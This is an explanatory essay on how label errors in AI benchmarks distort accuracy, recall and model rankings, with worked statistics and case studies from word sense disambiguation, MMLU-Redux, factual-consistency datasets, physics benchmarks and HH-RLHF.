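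Real annotation errors often follow a pattern. All four MCL-WiC labels that Hauer and Kondrak rejected were T, on items where a dictionary separates two related meanings. A system trained on 8,000 such labels could learn to ignore the same distinctions and be marked correct for doing so.

The best system in the 2021 MCL-WiC competition scored 93.3% in English. Three of 60 sampled training labels were wrong. If the test set has the same error rate as the training set, a system that answered every question correctly would score somewhere between 86.1% and 99.0%. If 5% of the test labels are wrong, and the best system's errors are independent of the label errors, it was right 98.1% of the time. If only one label in 60 is wrong, that figure is 94.8%. If more than 6.7% of the labels are wrong, the system's answers must have matched some of the wrong labels.

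Label errors can distort other scores much more than accuracy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sentences express some relation, and 2% of the labels in each group are wrong. One of the 50 loses its label, and 19 of the other 950 gain one. A perfect system then finds 49 of the 68 sentences labelled as having the relation. Its *recall*, the share of labelled cases it finds, is 72%, although its accuracy is 98%. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) shows by simulation that errors in the reference labels can push recall and similar measures up or down, by amounts that depend on how common the class is. These distortions affect datasets like TACRED, where about four in five examples have no relation.

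### Is agreement between annotators a ceiling?

A system can score higher than the rate at which annotators agree with each other, although researchers often treat that rate as the maximum. Suppose two annotators each label 90% of two-answer items correctly and make independent mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time. A perfect system agrees with each of them 90% of the time, which is higher because only the annotator makes mistakes in that comparison.

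A system can also outperform the annotators whose imperfect labels it learned from. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated two annotators who leaned towards the same answer on each item but chose partly at random. They trained a simple model on 1,000 items, half labelled by each annotator, and tested it on 100 new ones. Averaged over 100 runs, kappa was 0.16 between the annotators and about 0.35 between the model and an annotator. The model had learned to always give the more likely answer, whereas the annotators sometimes gave the other one.

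Richie and colleagues then made the simulation harder for the model. They gave the annotators different thresholds, made their choices less random, and let them use a second clue that the model did not have. The model still came out ahead in 26 of 27 combinations, losing only when the second clue was important and the annotators were consistent and shared a threshold. When the researchers also made the model's choices random, it lost in seven of the 27.

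Differences between the annotators helped the model, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. The simulations are very simple, but one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that annotator agreement is a strict ceiling on model performance. Richie and colleagues also cite 20 real systems that scored higher than annotator agreement.

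Word sense disambiguation appears to be another example. Hauer and Kondrak say that recent systems have surpassed an "agreement ceiling of around 70%" and suggest that WordNet's links between senses may be the reason. Those links may well help, but 70% agreement doesn't prevent systems from scoring higher.

Agreement limits how accurate the annotators can be. When two people give different answers to a two-answer item, one of them is wrong. If the MCL-WiC annotators disagreed on 1.6% of the English items they both labelled, their average error rate on all the items they both labelled was at least 0.8%. Any items they both got wrong would raise that rate.

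### Can label errors put the wrong system first?

When errors are independent, every system's score moves by the same rule, so the gap between systems A and B shrinks but keeps its direction:

$$r_A - r_B = (1 - 2e)(a_A - a_B)$$

If 5% of the labels in a two-answer dataset are wrong, a true lead of two points is reported as 1.8. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, found error rates of 6% to 21% in four such datasets. Even at 21%, a true lead of ten points would still be reported as about six.

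Label errors distort comparisons of error rates more. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a new system that halves the true error rate, from 10% to 5%, lowers the reported error rate from 14% to 9.5%, a reduction of only about a third.

Chance can still rank the worse system first. Suppose one system has a true accuracy of 91% and another 90%, their mistakes are unrelated, and the test has 1,000 items. Even with perfect labels, the worse system would score higher on about 21% of such tests. With 5% random label errors, that rises only to about 23%, so the main problem here is the size of the test.

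A systematic reversal requires label errors that favour one system. For two-answer items, with $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the shares of mislabelled items that the systems get right,

$$r_A - r_B = (a_A - a_B) - 2e\,(g_A - g_B)$$

B scores higher than A if A's lead in true accuracy is smaller than $2e(g_A - g_B)$, where $e$ is the share of labels that are wrong and $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the shares of mislabelled items that A and B answer correctly. Suppose A has a true accuracy of 91% and answers 90% of the mislabelled items correctly, while B has a true accuracy of 89% and answers 50% of them correctly. If 5% of the labels are wrong, A scores 87% and B scores 89%. Applying the correction formula to both scores widens the gap, giving 91.1% for A and 93.3% for B. The formula always gives the higher score the higher corrected value, so it cannot restore the right order.

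Fiedler studied this problem for answers graded by a language model, which may make more mistakes with one system than with another. If right and wrong answers have the same error rate $e$, using the same correction for both systems multiplies the resulting bias by $1/(1-2e)$. The multiplier is only 1.1 when 5% of labels are wrong, but it can be over three for a poor grader. In one of Fiedler's tests with real data, the corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

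*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports a similar result for medical tests. In its simulations, the estimated difference between two tests was strongly biased only when one test shared the reference's errors and the other did not.

Label errors affect some image classifiers more than others. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) compared 34 models on the ImageNet items whose labels crowd workers had corrected. NASNet, a large model, ranked first against the original wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small model, went from last to first. These items made up only 2.9% of the test, so the overall ranking hardly changed. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that if they made up 9%, ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on the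 corrected labels. The contrast may be exaggerated, because they used a ResNet-50 to find suspicious labels and propose corrections, which could favour models that resemble it.

Testing a ranking with random label errors therefore does not rule out systematic bias, as *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) acknowledges. The paper, which covers a safety benchmark graded by a language model, tested its model rankings by flipping labels at random 1,000 times, at rates based on observed disagreement. The rankings stayed almost the same (their average correlation with the original was between 0.93 and 0.98).

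A worst-case bound can show whether label errors could reverse the difference between two scores. If errors shift each score by at most $e$, a gap larger than $2e$ must have the right direction. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, applied this bound to labels describing thousands of benchmark papers, assuming up to 5% errors in each year's group. The share of papers that test AI agents rose by 19 points between 2024 and 2026, more than the 10 points that label errors could explain. The share with a fixed set of tasks fell by less than one point, so the true share could easily have risen.

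This bound is certain to hold, but it is too wide to settle most comparisons between leading systems, which often differ by only one or two percentage points. Narrowing it would require knowing how each system does on the mislabelled items, and a check that finds three errors in 60 items identifies only three of them.

### A forecast built from error rates

Hauer and Kondrak used similar reasoning to predict how often answers derived from ESCHER's senses would match MCL-WiC's labels if their hypothesis was true and the labels were correct.

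They started from ESCHER's accuracy on standard sense disambiguation tests, $p = 0.801$, and the average number of senses per word, $k = 4.73$. They assumed that its mistakes are independent and that all wrong senses are equally likely. The chance of picking any particular wrong sense is then

$$q = \frac{1-p}{k-1} = \frac{0.199}{3.73} = 0.053$$

For an item whose true answer is T, the derived answer is right if ESCHER picks the correct sense twice or the same wrong sense twice:

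$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{T}) = p^2 + (k-1)q^2 \approx 0.652$$

For an item whose true answer is F, the derived answer is wrong only if the two picks coincide. ESCHER can get one sentence right and wrongly choose the same sense for the other, which can happen in two ways, or it can choose one of the other $k-2$ senses for both:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{F}) = 1 - \big[2pq + (k-2)q^2\big] \approx 0.907$$

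The items are split evenly between the two answers, so the expected accuracy is the average, 77.9%. Hauer and Kondrak call the match with the observed 78.5% "strong empirical support" for their hypothesis.

The match between the forecast and the observed accuracy rules out a gross failure. If the labels had nothing to do with WordNet senses, the accuracy would have been about 50%. If a fifth of the items were exceptions or had wrong labels, the forecast would fall to about 67%. Taken at face value, the match means that at most about 4% of the items are exceptions or have wrong labels, because the 95% interval for the observed accuracy is 75.8% to 81.0%.

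But that limit starts from 0.801, which is itself a reported accuracy. If ESCHER's mistakes are independent of the wrong labels that Maru and colleagues' linguist found in those tests (8.0%), its true accuracy there is about 87%. The forecast for MCL-WiC then rises to 84.9%, and exceptions and wrong labels would have to affect about 9% of the items to bring it down to 78.5%. ESCHER might also do better on MCL-WiC because the MCL-WiC annotators chose sentences with clear contexts.

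The assumption that all wrong senses are equally likely has the opposite effect. A program usually confuses a sense with one or two close neighbours, so its wrong picks coincide more often than the calculation assumes. In the extreme case where ESCHER only chooses between two senses, $k$ is effectively 2 and the forecast drops to 68%. An underestimate of $p$ and an overestimate of $k$ could cancel out and produce a good match by accident. The match is therefore compatible with the hypothesis, but it is not enough to distinguish a dataset with no exceptions from one with several in every hundred items.

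Their 34% forecast for the reverse experiment is even less reliable. It is $0.88^{8.5}$, where 0.88 is LIORI's accuracy on word-in-context items and 8.5 is the average number of senses per word, on the assumption that a single mistake would make the final choice wrong. The formula should be applied to each word and the results averaged, which can give a very different figure. If half the words had two senses and half had 15, the average would still be 8.5, but the expected accuracy would be 46%, close to the observed 47.9%. Much of the apparent success could therefore come from words with few senses. LIORI also chose the sense with the highest score, so it could misclassify several others and still be right.

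## How far have corrected labels moved scores and rankings?

The cleanest way to measure the effect of label errors is to rescore a system's existing answers with corrected labels, so that any change in the score comes from the labels. Northcutt and colleagues did this for image classifiers in 2021, but the corrected ImageNet items were too few to change the overall ranking. Corrections have since had a larger effect in word sense disambiguation.

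### One set of answers, three sets of labels

The standard English test items for word sense disambiguation now have three sets of labels: the originals, the version that Maru and colleagues' linguist corrected in 2022, and lexEN, which adds three lexicographers' corrections from 2026. Philippov and colleagues scored the same answers against all three, using the 4,861 items that remain in lexEN. The first four systems below are general language models, and the other four are specialised systems trained on sense-labelled text.

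| System | Original labels | 2022 labels | lexEN | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% | +10.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% | +9.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% | +9.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.2% | 81.0% | 82.7% | +6.5 |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% | +3.1 |
| ESCHER | 77.7% | 80.8% | 81.4% | +3.7 |
| BEM | 76.6% | 79.3% | 79.7% | +3.1 |
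| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% | −1.4 |

SANDWiCH came first with the original labels, a point ahead of the best language model, but was six points behind with the 2022 labels. Anyone using only the original labels would have concluded that a specialised system could still beat the leading language models at this task.

The gains differ because the systems gave different answers to the items whose labels changed. A system gains credit where it had already chosen the new sense and loses credit where it had chosen the old one. Philippov and colleagues counted both for the last round of correction, in which the lexicographers changed 211 labels:

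| System | Items gained | Items lost | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 190 | 5 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 177 | 17 | 17 |
| ConSeC | 113 | 79 | 19 |
| BEM | 95 | 79 | 37 |

ConSeC had given the old label on 79 of the 211 items, and GPT-5.5 on five. SANDWiCH's score fell by 0.9 points in this round, so it lost credit on about 44 more items than it gained.

ConSeC, ESCHER and BEM were all trained on SemCor, whose labels may contain the same kinds of mistake as the test labels. To test this, Philippov and colleagues had leading language models relabel SemCor's 226,036 labelled words, then retrained the three systems without changing anything else. Accuracy rose by several points on test sets that the relabelling had not touched, closing about half of the gap to the leading language models, so part of the specialised systems' shortfall came from their training labels. However, the new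 labels also pass on the language models' labelling habits, which would raise accuracy on any item where those habits match the corrected label.

Many of the corrections concern fine distinctions between senses. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses and rescored the same answers, GPT-5.5's score rose by only four points over the two rounds, from 94.7% to 98.7%. ConSeC's score did not change in the second round.

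### Did GPT-5.5 pick its own corrections?

The lexicographers reviewed only labels that the answers of most GPT-5.5 variants disagreed with. GPT-5.5 had therefore already been marked wrong on almost all of these items, which is probably why it lost credit on only five. It ranked third of the three leading models with the 2022 labels and moved into first place after this review, in which its own variants' answers had determined which labels were reviewed.

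Philippov and colleagues made several checks for this bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, which had no part in the selection, gained 2.8 and 3.3 points in the same round, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 only after the selection, so it can't have influenced which items the lexicographers saw. On the 307 reviewed items that kept a label, Claude Fable 5 scored higher than GPT-5.5. The researchers also looked at 56 corrections that neither of the two other systems in the selection panel had flagged. There too, the outside models agreed with the lexicographers, while the specialised systems did worse.

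These results make it unlikely that the corrections merely reflect biases specific to GPT-5.5, but they don't rule out a bias that language models share. Philippov and colleagues counted how many of the 4,554 unreviewed labels the outside models rejected, as a substitute for checking a random sample. All five model families rejected 16 labels, and at least four rejected 51, or 1.1%. This count would miss any wrong label that all the models also gave.

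The first round of correction is better evidence on this point, because a linguist went through the items without a GPT-5.5 panel selecting them first. GPT-5.5 gained 6.4 points in that round, while ConSeC, ESCHER and BEM gained between 2.4 and 3.1. The language models' larger gains therefore don't depend on how Philippov and colleagues chose their items.

### The top three

The lexEN scores also do not establish that GPT-5.5 is the best of the three leading models. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap: 95.0% to 96.2% for GPT-5.5, 94.6% to 95.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 94.3% to 95.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two systems with overlapping intervals can still differ reliably when they answer the same items, because both tend to miss the hard ones. Philippov and colleagues therefore also compared the models in pairs, resampling the items many times and recalculating the difference between the two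 scores each time.

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 over Claude Fable 5 | 0.39 | −0.14 to 0.95 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.5 over Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.08 to 1.28 | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5 over Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.29 | −0.31 to 0.89 | 0.38 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two systems were equally good. Only the second comparison has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. But a low p-value is more likely to occur by chance when there are three comparisons. The standard Bonferroni correction therefore divides the threshold by three, to about 0.017, and none of the p-values is below that.

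Claude Fable 5 scores highest with the original labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the 2022 labels and GPT-5.5 with lexEN. The corrected labels show that all three models are well ahead of ConSeC and SANDWiCH on this test, but they don't show which of the three is best.

### Two-answer test sets

Nahum and colleagues found a similar split between general models and systems trained on benchmark labels. They used four datasets that label whether one text is factually consistent with another, for example whether a summary is faithful to its source. They drew 160 random items from each dataset for testing. An ensemble of four language models, each with four prompts, judged all 640 items. Where the ensemble disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers judged the item independently, without seeing either answer, and then tried to resolve any differences. All other items kept their original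 labels.

| Dataset | Task | Labels found wrong | Lower limit for the whole dataset | Labels the ensemble disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 16.9% | 11.6% | 39.4% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 21.2% | 15.8% | 34.4% |
| VitaminC | Fact checking | 8.1% | 4.4% | 17.5% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 6.2% | 3.0% | 22.5% |

The lower limit is the bottom end of a 95% exact interval for the share of wrong labels. The researchers overturned 84 of the roughly 182 labels the ensemble flagged, fewer than half. Some of the 84 may be debatable rather than clearly wrong, because the two researchers initially agreed on only 75.7% of the items they both judged (kappa 0.49).

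Nahum and colleagues then scored nine models against the old and new labels. They report that performance rose by up to 15%, but this is a relative change in a measure called ROC AUC. It gives the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen consistent text above a randomly chosen inconsistent one. GPT-4's value went from 0.81 to 0.93, which is 15% higher. The largest gain in accuracy was ten points:

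| Model | Accuracy, old labels | Accuracy, new labels | Rank by ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73% | 83% | 3rd to 1st |
| PaLM2 | 71% | 81% | 6th to 3rd |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 83% | 4th, unchanged |
| DeBERTa-v3, previously trained on inference | 87% | 87% | 1st to 2nd |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 76% | 73% | 2nd to 8th |

Because each item has only two possible answers, these changes are enough to calculate how each model did on the mislabelled items, which make up 13.1% of the test. GPT-4 must have answered about 88% of them correctly, and the plain DeBERTa-v3 only about 39%. Nahum and colleagues had trained both DeBERTa models on other items from the same four datasets, with the original labels. The plain version had apparently learned some of the annotators' mistakes and was marked correct for repeating them.

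The selection favours GPT-4 and PaLM2 because both belonged to the ensemble. Every changed label was replaced with the ensemble's answer, so the ensemble's own score could only rise. GPT-4o was not in the ensemble and still gained nine points, but it is only a weak control because it comes from the same developer as GPT-4.

### A hundred questions from every subject

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, from law to virology, and AI developers have long used it to advertise their models. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from each subject and had 14 experts check them. The 5,700 checked questions are called MMLU-Redux.

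Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. They checked 100 questions from each subject, regardless of the subject's size, and found that more than 9% of the checked questions were faulty. That raw figure gives small subjects too much weight, so the estimate weights each subject by its size.

The rates vary widely by subject. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, which gives an exact 95% interval of 47% to 67%. In logical fallacies, 26 were faulty (18% to 36%). These two subjects clearly differ, but samples of 100 can't separate subjects with closer rates, such as one with five faults (1.6% to 11.3%) and one with ten (4.9% to 17.6%). A subject with no faults in the sample could still have an error rate of 3.6%. All these intervals are somewhat too wide, because MMLU has only about 246 questions per subject on average and 100 is a large share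 of them. For a subject of average size, correcting for drawing without replacement narrows the margin by about a quarter.

Some questions are faulty for reasons other than a wrong gold label. About a third of the virology sample had wrong gold labels, including one question whose official answer recommends sending the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Other questions were unclear or had more than one right answer. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that is missing.

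Gema and colleagues report large changes in rank when they score models only on the sound questions. In virology, the largest Llama 3.1 model rises from 16th place to a tie for first. However, the new ranking uses only 43 questions, because the other 57 are faulty. The ten models in their comparison answer between 37 and 40 of the 43 correctly (86% to 93%), so three questions separate first place from tenth.

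Some of the other changes can't be due to label errors. On the human sexuality questions, GPT-4's score drops from 91% to 43%. Even if a fifth of the questions were faulty and GPT-4 had been given credit for all of them, removing them would only lower its score to 89%. The scores for the full set come from a public leaderboard, so the two runs may have differed in how they prompted the models or read their answers. MMLU-Redux is good evidence about MMLU's error rate, but much weaker evidence that the errors caused the wrong model to rank first.

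### Audits of harder and newer tests

Physicists have recently audited some of the hardest science tests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had faculty members and graduate researchers review questions in their own subfields from six benchmarks. Three of these draw on published exercises and exams. The other three consist of new questions by specialists, among them the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Scores are averages over four or five attempts, in per cent:

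| Benchmark | Questions before and after | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Order changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5 to 90.2 | 39.5 to 87.6 | 46.5 to 89.9 | Yes |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0 to 94.6 | 7.5 to 84.8 | 11.3 to 87.8 | No |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0 to 92.1 | 78.3 to 87.8 | 86.5 to 90.9 | Yes |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3 to 78.7 | 47.0 to 75.7 | 41.0 to 64.9 | No |
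| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0 to 87.2 | 53.5 to 85.2 | 50.5 to 78.1 | No |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3 to 87.5 | 28.6 to 78.2 | 17.7 to 54.6 | No |

Except on UGPhysics, these rises are far larger than any in word sense disambiguation, but wrong gold labels account for only part of them. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, most of the faults lay in the scoring program, which failed to recognise correct answers written in a different form. For instance, it gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ where the gold answer was the equivalent $\sqrt{6}P/18$. On CritPt, the researchers had no access to the official answers and derived their own. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the audited questions before any repairs to their wording, so most of the difference from its published 32.3% came from the evaluation method.

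The audit also did not select questions at random. On the first four benchmarks in the table, the physicists saw only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong, and they removed the flawed ones. Flawed questions stayed in if any of its attempts had been marked correct. On HLE-Physics, if GPT-5.6-Sol had scored zero on the 86 missing questions, dropping them would by itself raise its score from 47.3% to 82%. The experts may well have been right about every question they rejected, but the procedure still favours the model whose failures they examined. On both benchmarks where the order changed, GPT-5.6-Sol moved into first place, by 0.3 points on PHYBench and 1.2 points on UGPhysics. With 87 and 82 questions, those leads amount to about one question or less.

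CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, gives the clearest before-and-after comparison. Ansari and colleagues kept 49 of its 50 questions, repaired 29 of them, and used the same scoring method throughout. All three models gained more than 25 points, and their ranking did not change. Because the wording of some questions changed, the models had to answer again, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of correcting the labels.

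Land and Bikel's seven benchmarks included GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of expert-written science questions. Judging its labels takes specialist knowledge, so they counted all of them as correct when they measured how well their method worked. Their audit therefore gives no error rate for GPQA Diamond.

In a medical audit in *From Small to Large* (2026), the language model Claude Opus 5.5 judged the official answers to 612 questions: 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve tested models had missed, and 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve had answered correctly. It did not see which group each question came from or how the models had answered. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the official answers, re-examined all 136 that Claude had flagged and upheld 125 of the flags. No clinician has yet confirmed them.

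Removing the 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that two tied DeepSeek models moved 0.3 points apart. One reason is that at least 59 of the 125 questions were missed by all twelve models, and removing a question that every model missed raises all their scores about equally. At most six flags can have come from the random group, but those are the flags that would reveal wrong labels that every model's answer had matched.

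*AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) discusses BenchMarker, a tool that Balepur and colleagues used to look for badly written questions in twelve benchmarks. Removing the questions it flagged changed model rankings more than removing random ones. But badly written questions may also differ from the rest in topic or difficulty, so the writing faults may not have caused the shift. When a language model instead rewrote flawed questions from one benchmark, BenchMarker detected new flaws in 56% to 68% of the revised versions.

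One round of correction usually misses some errors. For *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), an expert reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of several benchmarks and found 16 invalid ones that an earlier revision had missed. Some official answers to school mathematics problems, for example, treated percentage growth as adding the same amount each year.

### Corrections with little effect

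In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, people marked the better of two chatbot answers. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, audited its 8,552 test pairs. They flagged 450 pairs by measuring how much a model's confidence in each label changed when it saw similar pairs first. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with a conflicting neighbour and confirmed 191 label errors.

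Three other models disagreed with the human label on about 37% of all test pairs, but on 73% to 83% of the confirmed errors. Song and colleagues conclude that models lose points on the benchmark for giving the better answer. This is plausible, but the evidence comes entirely from language models. When the researchers added Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges of the same pairs, all three judges agreed on only 48% of them. All three confirmed only 38 errors, and the tested models disagreed with the human label on 87% to 95% of those. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the tested models and the judges may simply share preferences.

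Repairing the test labels barely changed the overall scores. The researchers trained one model on four versions of the training data. With the repaired labels, the accuracy of the version trained on uncleaned data rose from 68.45% to 69.18%. The other three rose by similar amounts, and the ranking did not change. The scores could not have moved much, because the repair reversed only 142 labels, or 1.7% of the test.

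Those 142 may be only a small part of the problem. Gemini also flagged the labels of 18.4% of randomly chosen test pairs, which would mean nearly 1,600 contested labels in the whole test. Many of these are probably matters of taste, since people often disagree about which of two answers is better. Nobody can say how far a full correction would move the scores until people judge a random sample.

Checking sometimes finds few label errors. For *MIRROR*, a benchmark of how well language models assess their own limits, Wang (2026) personally judged 420 items without seeing the automatic scores and compared these judgements with the automatic labels. The two differed on 42 items. In 40 of these, a program had failed to extract the model's answer correctly, one item was ambiguous, and only one had a label error. Correcting that error lowered one of the benchmark's main measures, the average gap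 between a model's accuracy when it bets on its answers and when it answers freely, from 0.170 to 0.161.

One error in 420 items is 0.24%, but this isn't the error rate for the benchmark's bank of 5,000 questions, because more than half of the items came from a separate experiment on detecting false premises. Only 50 items came from the experiment that uses the whole question bank. The single error was among them, which gives an exact confidence interval of 0.05% to 10.6%. The 40 extraction failures also matter to anyone using the scores, because a model loses the same credit when a program misreads its right answer as when a wrong label rejects it.
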